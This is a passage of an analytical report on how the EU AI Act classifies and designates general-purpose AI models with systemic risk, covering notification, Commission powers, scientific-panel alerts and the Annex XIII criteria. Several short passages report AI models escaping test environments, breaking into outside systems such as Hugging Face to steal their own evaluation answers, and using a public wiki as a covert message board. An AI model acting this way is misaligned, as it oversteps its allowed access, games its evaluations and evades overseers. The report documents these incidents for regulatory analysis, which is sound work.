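A higher threshold alone would widen the gap. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, along with a rebuttal mechanism, although Article 52(2) already contains one.

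### What is publicly known

Providers that were already training or planning a systemic-risk model when the duty took effect on 2 August 2025 had until 16 August to notify. The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals from the start.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the number of notifications, the names of notified models, any decision on a rebuttal, or the list of systemic-risk models that Article 52(6) requires. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), which announced the start of enforcement, mentions none of these.

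Indirect evidence suggests that the AI Office knows about at least some of the models. The European Commission writes that the Office has received information from providers of the most advanced models since 2025 and has held technical dialogues with them. But according to Bertuzzi (2026), an AI Office official said in March 2026 that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information.

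The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The Office must therefore have had some idea of who these providers were. It could have learned this from notifications, signatures on the Code of Practice or published estimates.

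Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received requests, mainly companies not yet in informal contact with the Office. The Commission declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU, but it confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used a public wiki as a message board. The Act requires such reports only for systemic-risk models, so OpenAI probably considers at least one of its models to be in that class. The incident report does not show whether or when OpenAI filed a notification.

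Outside researchers have to guess which models count as systemic-risk models. AIAL, a research group in Ireland, checked which providers had published the required summaries of their training data in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). AIAL treats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol as systemic-risk models because of their size, technical advances and position at the frontier. It found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. Every provider must publish a summary, so a missing one does not show whether a company notified a systemic-risk model.

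Without the official list, outsiders cannot tell whether a provider never reported its model or the Commission accepted its rebuttal. Protecting trade secrets could justify leaving an unannounced model off the list. That reason is much weaker for a model already on sale, since the Commission could publish its name without revealing how much computation went into it.

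## Designation on the Commission's own initiative

Article 52 gives the Commission two powers to designate a model on its own initiative. Article 52(1) covers models that the provider should have reported, and Article 52(4) covers models that qualify on the basis of the Annex XIII criteria. The choice of power determines when the provider's duties begin and whether the Commission can fine the provider for the period before the decision.

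### When the duties begin

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model with high-impact capabilities is classified as having systemic risk without any Commission decision. If its provider failed to report it, designation only confirms that status. When the Commission instead designates a model based on the criteria, the decision itself gives the model that status.

| | Missed notification, Article 52(1) | Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) |
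|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to establish | The model met the condition and the provider did not report it | The model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| When the duties begin | When the model met the condition | When the provider learns of the decision |
| Fine for the time before the decision | Possible | No, as far as the systemic-risk duties go |

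Suppose the model from the worked example, at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, passes the threshold on 1 March 2027. Its developer sells it in the EU without notifying the Commission, which finds out and designates the model on 1 October. By then the notification is more than six months late. The developer has also been required for seven months to assess risks, evaluate the model, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity, and the Commission can fine it for any duty it neglected. If the developer had stopped training at 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP and the Commission had designated the model under the criteria on the same date, none of these duties would have applied before 1 October.

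A developer that fails to notify the Commission is unlikely to avoid a fine by waiting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure for evaluations and fines, gives the Commission five years to impose one. If the breach continues, the five years start only when it ends, and a failure to notify would presumably count as continuing. A request for information restarts the period, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time in court.

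The power in Article 52(1) is broader in the Act than in the guidelines. The Act applies it to any model "presenting systemic risks" that nobody has notified, and does not mention fault. *Recital 113*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's edition of the Act, also includes models that qualify but had "not been known" before. The guidelines mention only providers that breached their duty to notify. The difference matters for the developer whose model matches the most advanced models with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and who, in the Commission's view, has no duty to notify. Under the guidelines, the Commission would have to use the criteria and accept the later starting date. Under the Act's wording, it could use Article 52(1) without alleging a breach.

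### A power without an obligation

Under both provisions, the Commission "may" designate a model. Article 52 uses "shall" elsewhere, requiring the Commission to reject a rebuttal that falls short and to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published. The Commission can therefore choose not to designate a model that it knows qualifies, and it has no deadline for deciding.

This discretion has limited legal effect for a model above the threshold. The model is in the class with or without a designation, and Article 52 does not make designation a precondition for fining the provider. A designation would still give the Commission a formal decision on the model's status. The discretion matters far more below the threshold, because in practice a provider that hears nothing from the Commission will treat its model as outside the class.

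The Commission has sensible reasons not to designate every model that qualifies. A model that equals the best in March may have fallen behind by the time the Commission has heard the provider and written its decision. The provider may also voluntarily agree to the duties. But two companies with equally capable models can face very different costs if the Commission designates only one of the models.

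More detailed rules on the criteria would narrow that discretion, but the Commission has left them for 2026. It can still designate models using Annex XIII as it stands, but it would have to decide in each case how much weight to give each criterion.

### How the Commission could find an unreported model

The Commission now has formal powers of investigation, and others can report a provider to it through several channels. Not all of these powers and channels can be used for a model that is not yet in the systemic-risk class.

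| Source of information | What it covers | Usable before classification? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information, Article 91 | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Yes, to check compliance |
| Evaluation for compliance, Article 92(1)(a) | Any general-purpose model, if the information from requests is insufficient | Yes |
| Evaluation of systemic risks, Article 92(1)(b) | Systemic-risk models | No |
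| Whistleblower tool | Possible breaches of the Act, reported by people who work with providers | Yes |
| Complaints by downstream companies | Breaches of Articles 53 to 55 | Yes, but not for a missed notification alone |
| General complaint tool | AI systems that the AI Office supervises | Only indirectly |

The simplest way for the Commission to find a model above the threshold is to ask the provider how much computation was used to train it. Under Article 91, the Commission may request a provider's documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*. Annex XI of the Act requires the ordinary technical documentation to include the training computation. Developers of open-source models outside the systemic-risk class do not have to keep that documentation, but the Commission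 could request the figure as additional information, since it shows whether they should have notified.

A model below the threshold is harder to investigate. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations* sets out two grounds on which the AI Office may test a model's capabilities. It may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, but only if the model is already classified as having systemic risk. It may also evaluate any general-purpose model to check the provider's compliance, if the provider's answers to its requests are not enough. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

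The compliance ground is a poor fit here because the Commission's guidelines tie the duty to notify to computation, which no test of a finished model can measure reliably. If high-impact capabilities alone triggered the duty, a capability test would show whether the provider had broken it. The guidelines relieve developers of the need to judge their own rank, but they also weaken the Commission's best legal argument for testing models before designating them.

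The AI Office can partly avoid this problem by testing a released model as any other customer would, which requires no special power. This works well for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. With a model behind a paid service, the office would see only the outputs that the developer's safeguards allow.

Formal access under the European Commission's implementing regulation goes much further and can include the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. In urgent cases it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears at first sight to have broken the Act. This power covers any general-purpose model, so the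 Commission could stop a dangerous release without designating the model first. The regulation, in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, has no procedure for designating models.

The whistleblower tool is the reporting channel best suited to a missed notification, because an employee may know how much computation a training run used. Companies that build products on a model see how well it performs but not how much computation went into it. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes their channel as covering Articles 53 to 55, but the duty to notify is in Article 52. They could complain that a provider neglects the systemic-risk duties in Article 55, but without a public list of models with systemic risk they cannot check whether those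 duties apply. Some may also hesitate to report a supplier they depend on. Two of the three routes require complainants to give their names, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, although the Commission promises confidentiality.

The recital on designation expects the AI Office to monitor models as well as receive alerts from the scientific panel. In July 2026, news of security breaches by AI models came from the companies that developed them. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to their own evaluation. Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog", as quoted in The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*.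 Anthropic then reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

These incidents also exposed a limit on the Commission's power to designate. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reported that it is unclear how this exemption works when a model breaks out of a test that its developer meant to contain. If the exemption holds, the Commission cannot designate an unreleased model, however capable, until its developer places it on the market or uses it internally in a way that counts as doing so. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an EU investigation into both companies that raises this question.

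### The requests of August 2026

The requests of 24 August 2026 were the AI Office's first use of its formal powers. They went to companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). The Commission has not named the companies.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a "simple request", though it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer. Under the AI Act, however, the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing to answer, as Stan (2026) points out in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

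A Commission spokesman said that the questions were mostly about safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. It describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) gives more detail, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In this account there were two sets of questions. More than 30 companies received questions on copyright, including the public summary of training content. A smaller group of advanced developers had to explain:

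- how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by other AI systems
- what access they give outside evaluators, and whether they follow the evaluators' safety recommendations
- how they monitor the use of their models after release

According to Virkkunen, the Commission did not send letters to some developers with which it was already in close dialogue, so not receiving one does not mean that the Commission considers a company's models harmless. The news site Euractiv asked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral whether they had received a letter, and none had answered when it published the interview.

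These questions would help the AI Office supervise models it already regards as systemic-risk models more than they would help it find unreported ones. The Commission has not said publicly whether it also asked how much computation providers used to train their models. But Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects providers to have checked their models against the criteria for systemic risk, and a provider that gives a misleading answer on that point risks a fine.

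### The record so far

As of early December 2026, the Commission has not announced any designation under either power. The public list, which Article 52(6) has required for sixteen months, does not appear to exist either. The Commission could have designated a model without announcing it, but it would then have to put the model on the list unless protecting trade secrets prevented this.

The lack of designations may have explanations other than neglect by the Commission. If a provider reports its model and accepts the duties, the Commission does not need to designate it. The Commission may also be settling doubtful cases in its compliance dialogues. Designating a model that was on the market before August 2025 would have little immediate effect, because its provider has until August 2027 to comply.

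The missing list is harder to excuse, because it should include notified models as well as designated ones. Article 52(6) sets no date for the first version, so the Commission has not missed a fixed deadline. But OpenAI's incident report suggests that at least one model belongs on the list.

### Staff, expertise and outside pressure

The AI Office employs more than 140 people. Over 40 of them work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These details come from Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. In late July 2026, The Next Web reported that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 people. That week the Commission said it was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, McNeil (2026) reports in *Brussels responds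 to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The reports do not make clear how far these figures overlap.

Five members of the European Parliament warned the Commission in May that the Office's resources were not keeping up with its tasks. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

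Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the Office, which then had about 125 staff, had not filled senior posts including head of the safety unit and lead scientific adviser. It also found that the unit had attracted strong specialists from Oxford, Google and the UK's AI Security Institute. The Office has since appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser.

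Limited access to models was a more serious weakness. In the months before August 2026, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for access to Mythos, according to CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank. CEPS wants the AI Office to be able to test offensive cyber capabilities itself rather than rely on developers' attestations. Both episodes happened before the Commission could demand access, so they are weak evidence of what it can achieve now.

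Designating a model also takes far less work than supervising it for years. If a provider answers a request honestly, its FLOP figure is enough to show that it missed a notification. Designating a model on the criteria requires comparing it with the leading models, but 40 specialists should manage that for a few models a year, especially for models they can download. The staff shortage would matter more if the Office also had to watch every new release, assess dozens of rebuttals and then supervise all the models in the class.

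Political pressure may be a greater obstacle than staffing. Most of the models that could qualify come from American and Chinese companies, and McNeil notes that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have irritated President Trump. The computing threshold gives the Commission some protection from this pressure, because it applies to every company and officials do not choose who exceeds it. A designation under Article 52(4) singles out one company's model, so that company's government can press the Commission not to make it. The article provides only that the Commission "may" designate a model, so the Commission can give in without breaking any rule.

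The Commission's conduct under other laws suggests that it does not always do so. In January 2026 it opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on the platform X, under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Euronews (2026) quoted Virkkunen saying that Europeans were "very committed to our rules". In July, according to McNeil, the EU fined large technology companies billions of euros within about a week.

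Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The team that ran those cases was larger than the AI Office's and could draw on years of experience in competition law.

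## Alerts from the scientific panel

The Commission must know about a model before it can designate it on its own initiative. Article 68 of the AI Act provides outside help through a scientific panel, which can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a particular model. The alert does not bind the Commission, but the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on it.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the European Commission meant to rely on alerts from the scientific panel in the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But it appointed the panel's members only on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so there was no panel to issue alerts for the first ten of those twelve months.

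### Members and their independence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for the panel. The Commission selects up to 60 members through an open call, and they serve renewable two-year terms. If enough qualified people apply, each EU country has one to three members, and so do Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. At least four-fifths of the panel must be nationals of these 30 countries.

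The panel has its full 60 members. On the European Commission's list, updated in November 2026, 49 are nationals of those countries and 11 come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The panel includes two Americans, one Chinese member and two Canadians, one of whom is Yoshua Bengio. The chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës.

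Most of the panel's members work in academia, and ten belong to the research network ELLIS (ELLIS, 2026). Others, including Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, work for nonprofits (CAIS, 2026). The panel's specialities include capability testing, cyberattacks and the measurement of computation, all of which are relevant to whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

During their term, panel members may not work for or have a contract with a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models if this could affect their independence. They must declare any other interest that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The panel's secretariat publishes the declarations.

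Former employees of a developer, such as Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI until 2024, can serve on the panel. The rule is less clear about researchers whose employer tests models under a contract with the developer, because the researchers themselves are not parties to that contract. The secretariat must manage such conflicts, and the Commission must consider them when it assigns tasks. The regulation does not specify whether a member with a conflict may vote on an alert.

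The panel is less independent of the Commission than of the companies. Members may not take instructions from anyone, but the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre run the secretariat, and the panel can adopt its rules of procedure only with the secretariat's agreement. The Commission appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation. It pays members only for tasks the AI Office requests, so experts who prepare an alert on their own initiative are unpaid. One listed member, Alessandro Abate, appears to be the computer scientist whom the AI Office appointed as its lead scientific adviser.

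### From suspicion to vote

Article 90 allows the scientific panel to send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model (a) poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or (b) meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class in Article 51. "Reason to suspect" is a low standard that does not require the panel to prove its case.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer does not have to report a model that matches the best in the world after only 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training, so the panel may be the first to flag it. Any of its members can start preparing an alert without permission. If the model's weights are public, they can test it themselves. Otherwise, they can use published benchmark results or pay to use the model.

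Each further step needs more support within the panel.

| Step | Members needed out of 60 | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare an alert | No minimum | Members gather evidence |
| Ask for a hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair may ask the secretariat to organise it |
| Ask for information from the provider | 20 | The AI Office decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate |
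| Issue the alert | 31 | The AI Office decides whether to act |

A hearing is a poor way to investigate a sensitive case, because the Commission must publish who took part and what they concluded.

The regulation requires a majority of all members, so abstentions and absences make an alert harder to pass. The panel's rules of procedure must also provide for voting by silence procedure, in which a proposal normally passes unless members object in time. If the panel used that procedure for alerts, a member's failure to respond would count in favour of the alert.

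An alert can be short. Under Article 90(3), in the online edition by ai-act-law.eu, it must give a point of contact at the provider, the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and any other information the panel considers relevant, including what it has gathered on its own initiative. The paragraph refers to the provider of a model "with systemic risk", although a classification alert may well concern a model not yet classified that way. Neither the Act nor the regulation requires the panel to hear the provider before issuing an alert.

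### Information from the provider

The panel can ask the Commission to request documents and information from a company under Article 91 and to share the answers with the panel, but it cannot demand anything from the company directly.

Only a rapporteur, the panel member in charge of a particular task, can ask for a provider's data, and a third of the panel must approve the request. Members who start an alert on their own therefore need the Commission or the secretariat to make one of them rapporteur first. The rapporteur must show that the task is impossible without the information and that the request covers no more than necessary.

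The AI Office decides within two weeks of receiving a complete request. It weighs the panel's need against the protection of trade secrets, and must give reasons if it refuses. Even if the Office finds the request justified, the regulation provides only that it "may" prepare a decision for the Commission.

When the provider's answers arrive, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see them, for a limited time. The AI Office can still withhold them if it expects security or confidentiality problems. The other 57 members must vote on the alert without seeing them. In the example, the provider might hand over internal test results that establish the model's rank. The rapporteur could tell colleagues that the results support an alert, but would have to be careful about disclosing them. Members may be reluctant to accuse a company based on evidence they haven't seen, especially if the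 public evidence is weak.

### What the AI Office must do

Once the AI Office has a complete alert, it has two weeks to decide whether to launch measures under Articles 91 to 93. These are requests for information, evaluations of the model, and requests that the provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If it decides against all of them, it must close the alert. The Office can delay the two-week deadline by asking the panel for more information, since the alert does not count as complete until the panel supplies it.

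Articles 91 to 93 do not include designation among their measures, so the two-week limit applies only to the decision to investigate. The Commission has no deadline for deciding whether to designate the model. A strict reading of the regulation would require the AI Office to close an alert even when it already had enough evidence to move straight to designation, though the Commission could still designate the model afterwards.

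The AI Office must inform the member states' AI Board before it launches a measure, but it does not need the Board's approval to act on an alert. If the Office launches a measure, the secretariat appoints a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel to advise the Commission.

If the Office closes the alert, the regulation does not require it to give the panel reasons or tell the Board. For the panel's requests for information, however, the Office must explain a refusal and report regularly to the Board. The difference is odd, since an alert needs more votes than a request and may concern a serious danger.

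### The reference in Article 52(4)

Under Article 52(4), in the European Commission's online edition, the Commission may designate a model based on the Annex XIII criteria, either on its own initiative ("ex officio") or after an alert under Article 90(1), point (a), which covers concrete risks. The reference to point (a) is surprising because designation is a decision about classification, so one would expect it to follow a classification alert.

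Read literally, the provision means that only a risk alert can lead to designation under the criteria. A classification alert could start an investigation but could not formally trigger the decision. It is hard to see why legislators would want this, because the panel would have to suspect a concrete risk to start a procedure that depends on a model's size, capabilities and reach.

The reference may also reflect a split between the models that each kind of alert covers. Classification alerts would cover models that already belong in the class because of their high-impact capabilities, and the Commission could designate these under Article 52(1) if their providers had not reported them. Risk alerts would cover the remaining models, which enter the class only through a decision based on Annex XIII. This reading makes sense of both articles, but it fits badly with Article 51, which mentions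 designation after a qualified alert without limiting the ground. The European Commission's *Recital 163* also describes the second ground broadly, as a model meeting "the criteria that would lead to a classification".

The most likely explanation is an old drafting mistake. An undated draft of the provision, in Algolia's *Article 52b*, already refers to point (a), and concrete risk was already the first ground in *Article 68h*, the February 2024 version of the article on alerts. A late renumbering is therefore unlikely to be the cause. Article 92 on evaluations also refers to point (a), which makes sense there because a concrete risk is a good reason to test a model. Parliament and the Council did not change the wording of Article 52 when they amended the Act in July 2026.

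The difference between the two grounds hardly matters for designation. After a classification alert, the Commission can adopt the same decision on its own initiative, with the same criteria and the same starting date for the provider's duties. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) treats designation as a possible result of an alert without distinguishing between the grounds. A provider could object if the Commission based its decision solely on a classification alert, but the Commission can avoid the objection by stating that it acts on its own initiative. The panel can also invoke both grounds when it has evidence for both.

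### What an alert adds

The Commission can designate a model without an alert, so an alert is useful mainly for the investigation and for the Commission's position afterwards.

An alert may widen the AI Office's power to test models. Ordinarily, the office cannot test a model for systemic risks until the model is in the systemic-risk class. After an alert, Article 90(2) allows the Commission to use its investigative powers "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the alert is about classification, the matter is whether the model belongs in the class, so the AI Office could argue that it may test a model nobody has classified. A provider could reply that Article 90 only refers to the powers in Article 92, so the conditions on those powers still apply. The text supports either argument, but the AI Office's is stronger with an alert than without one.

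An alert also brings in expertise that the Office may lack, since the panel's members include specialists who test frontier models professionally. If a foreign government accuses the Commission of singling out one of that country's companies, the Commission can point to a reasoned finding by scientists from many countries. In a later court case, the alert would be part of the evidence for the designation, but it would carry less weight if the panel had relied on material that most of its members could not see.

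Public pressure is less certain because the regulation does not list alerts among the documents the secretariat must publish. It lists only the panel's opinions and recommendations, apart from confidential material. Panel members also sign a declaration of confidentiality. If the AI Office closed an alert, the public and the member states might never learn of it.

The panel would also struggle to find a model that its developer has kept hidden. It has no investigative staff, and anything beyond public information has to come through the AI Office, which itself relies on the companies. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three nonprofit groups complained that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results. Until it does, the panel will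 be more useful for released models that outsiders can test than for those that companies run internally.

### The record of alerts

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the panel has issued an alert. The European Commission mentions none on its page about the panel or in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, its report on the meeting of 23 November. An alert could have gone unpublished under the confidentiality rules.

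The panel has instead influenced enforcement through ordinary advice. It held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of their models, whether humans can still monitor models effectively, and AI that improves itself. Afterwards it contributed questions to the requests for information that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had since changed in their risk assessments and safety and security practices.

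An alert would have added little in these cases, because the Commission already knew about the incidents and was investigating them. The panel is also new. At the November meeting, its first in person, members were still working out the scope of their initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

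## The Annex XIII criteria and how they can be measured

The Commission can designate a model under Article 52(4) only on the basis of Annex XIII, whether or not it has received an alert. The EU AI Act's *Annex XIII* (2024) contains seven criteria, lettered (a) to (g), only one of which sets a numerical threshold. The Commission "shall take into account" these criteria when it decides whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

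### Parameters, data and computation

Criterion (a) is the number of parameters. The provider knows it exactly, and anyone can look it up for an open-weight model. It is a weak guide to capability, partly because distillation can transfer much of a large model's capability to a smaller one. The annex does not specify whether to count all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model or only those it uses for each token.

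Criterion (b) is "the quality or size of the data set", for example in tokens. Tokens measure only size, and quality has no accepted unit. If a developer filters 30 trillion tokens of web text down to the best 10 trillion, the data set becomes smaller but better. The criterion could then count for or against designation, depending on whether the Commission uses quality or size.

Criterion (c) is the amount of computation used for training, with no minimum. If the Commission has no FLOP count, it can rely on the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. Duration is a poor measure of computation on its own, since the 66-day run on 4,000 chips in the earlier example would take 33 days on 8,000. Energy is a better substitute, although newer chips use less of it for the same work. But Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported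 that the Commission had given low priority to a method for estimating energy consumption.

These three criteria overlap heavily. Under the architecture method, any two of the figures determine the third for a dense model. If the Commission treated them as separate evidence, it would count the scale of training three times. They are also least useful for the models whose designation matters most. A model that matched the best in the world after only 6 × 10^24 FLOP of training would look unremarkable on all three, except perhaps for the quality of its data.

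### Inputs, outputs and capabilities

Criterion (d) concerns the types of input and output, such as text, images or a combination. The annex refers to "state of the art thresholds" for high-impact capabilities in each type but does not set any. Such thresholds would let the Commission compare a video model with other video models, which makes more sense than testing it on language.

The same criterion also covers specific types of input and output, such as biological sequences. A model that designs proteins or DNA could be relevant to biological weapons even if it cannot hold a conversation. But the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, and a model that handles only biological sequences may be too narrow to count as one.

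Criterion (e) is the only one that directly concerns what a model can do. It covers benchmarks and other evaluations of capabilities, including:

- how many tasks the model can do without additional training
- how well it learns new, distinct tasks
- its autonomy and scalability
- the tools it has access to

This criterion is the most likely to identify the model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Its main difficulty is that tools often belong to the software around a model. One company may connect a model to a web browser and another to laboratory equipment, perhaps without the provider's knowledge, so the Commission's result would depend on which arrangement it tested. The drafters expected some of this. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, a model's full range of capabilities may become clearer once it is on the market or other companies start working with it.

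### Business users and end-users

Criterion (f) is whether a model has a high impact on the EU's internal market because of its reach. The law presumes that it does once at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU have access to it.

This presumption has much less effect than the one for computation. Passing 10,000 business users meets only one of the seven criteria, and the provider does not have to report anything.

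The figure is low for a successful model. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, whose heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Services Act counts individuals as well as businesses, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is very wide. The AI Act's presumption may not require anyone to use the model, because the annex refers to users to whom it "has been made available". If a cloud company offers a model to 50,000 registered business customers and only 400 try it, the presumption could still apply.

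The Act does not define a business user, so a freelancer may count as much as a bank. The criterion also does not measure how heavily businesses depend on the model. Ten banks that use it to decide on loans could matter more than 10,000 shops that use it to write product descriptions. Businesses that use open-weight models are also hard to count, because they can download and run a model without registering with anybody.

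Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users. It has no threshold and, unlike the business-user presumption, is not limited to the EU. It leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account, and may leave out those who use the model inside another company's product, since they register with that company, not the model's provider.

### An overall assessment without weights

The Act does not rank the seven criteria or require a model to meet a minimum number of them. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission must therefore consider all seven, but it could presumably designate a model that stands out on only one of them, such as autonomy.

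The lack of a fixed formula helps with unusual models, which a formula might miss, but it makes the outcome hard for providers to predict. For example, suppose one provider has a small model that is excellent at programming but has few users, and another has a mediocre chatbot with 30 million users. Neither provider can tell from the annex which model is closer to designation, or whether either is close.

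Article 52(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 52.4*, allows the Commission to amend Annex XIII by delegated act, "specifying and updating the criteria". The Commission could use this power to weight the criteria, name benchmarks or set a threshold for the number of end-users.

### Whether reach alone is enough

Experts disagree about whether the Commission could legally designate the mediocre chatbot just because so many people use it, if its capabilities are two years behind the best models.

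In the European Commission's text, Article 51(1)(b) covers models with "capabilities or an impact equivalent to those set out in point (a)". The word "or" suggests that impact alone can be enough, but point (a) mentions only capabilities, so there is no impact to compare with. The phrase probably means an impact as large as that of a model with high-impact capabilities. Recital 111 is clearer, since under it a model presents systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach".

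The definition in Article 3(65) supports the opposite reading, because it limits systemic risks to those specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues argue from this definition that a model belongs in the class only if it both has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. They admit that Article 51 seems at first to make capabilities sufficient, but they think that reading would wrongly include a leading model that posed no systemic risk, for example because its guardrails were nearly perfect.

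Much depends on the word "specific", and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings of it:

- The whole category of risk, such as help with cyberattacks, must be new in the most advanced models. This would exclude many kinds of risk, because older models also pose them.
- The risk must be significantly greater in the most advanced models than in others.
- The risk must come from abilities that the most advanced models have, even if other models have them too, such as writing text. This would include bias and false information in ordinary chatbots.

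They conclude that the second reading fits the Act best. It would probably exclude the popular chatbot, whose biases need not be milder or worse than those of a leading model. They regret this outcome, and cite image models used to make fake nude pictures as an example of serious harm from less advanced models. They want legislators to define systemic risk broadly and to decide separately which models should carry the extra duties.

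Röttger, Hovy and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, think the Act allows the Commission to take reach into account. They cite recital 111, the annex and the definition of systemic risk, which mentions reach. However, they propose reach as one criterion among several and do not argue that it is enough on its own.

The wording of Article 51(1)(b) and recital 111 favours the argument that the Commission can designate the chatbot. If every model in the class needed frontier capabilities, the words "or an impact" would have little purpose. But designation might achieve little, because Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and on the narrow definition the chatbot would have few or none. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could also point to the model's autonomy or to evidence of harm.

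The claim that the Commission must also prove a systemic risk for a highly capable model is less convincing. Article 52(2) allows the provider to argue that such a model exceptionally poses no such risk, which puts the burden on the provider. The guardrails example also conflicts with the Commission's position that safeguards do not take a model out of the class.

### A standard that moves

The Commission has to compare a model with "the most advanced" ones, but the Act does not specify whether that group is, for example, the top three or the top 20. The size of the group matters more when many developers release models of similar quality.

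The group of most advanced models also changes with every major release. Hacker and colleagues call this a "moving target problem", because a model can drop out of the group while its risks and uses stay the same. They add that the boundary is especially unclear when progress slows and many models reach a similar level. The Digital Services Act largely avoids the problem, since a platform keeps its status as long as it has enough users, however old its technology.

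A moving standard is defensible if the purpose is to watch for new dangers, because new abilities first appear in the leading models and supervisors have limited time. It works poorly for harms that depend on widespread use, because an older model may gain users for years after better ones overtake it.

In practice, the moving standard mainly affects new decisions. A model above 10^25 FLOP stays above it, since its training computation cannot shrink, and a designated model does not automatically leave the class when rivals improve. For new decisions, the Commission needs some way of measuring where the frontier is.

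### Turning benchmark scores into one number

Three of the studies that the Joint Research Centre published in October 2025 propose ways to measure capabilities, reach and harmful behaviour. They came from a pool of 15 outside experts and give their authors' opinions, not Commission policy.

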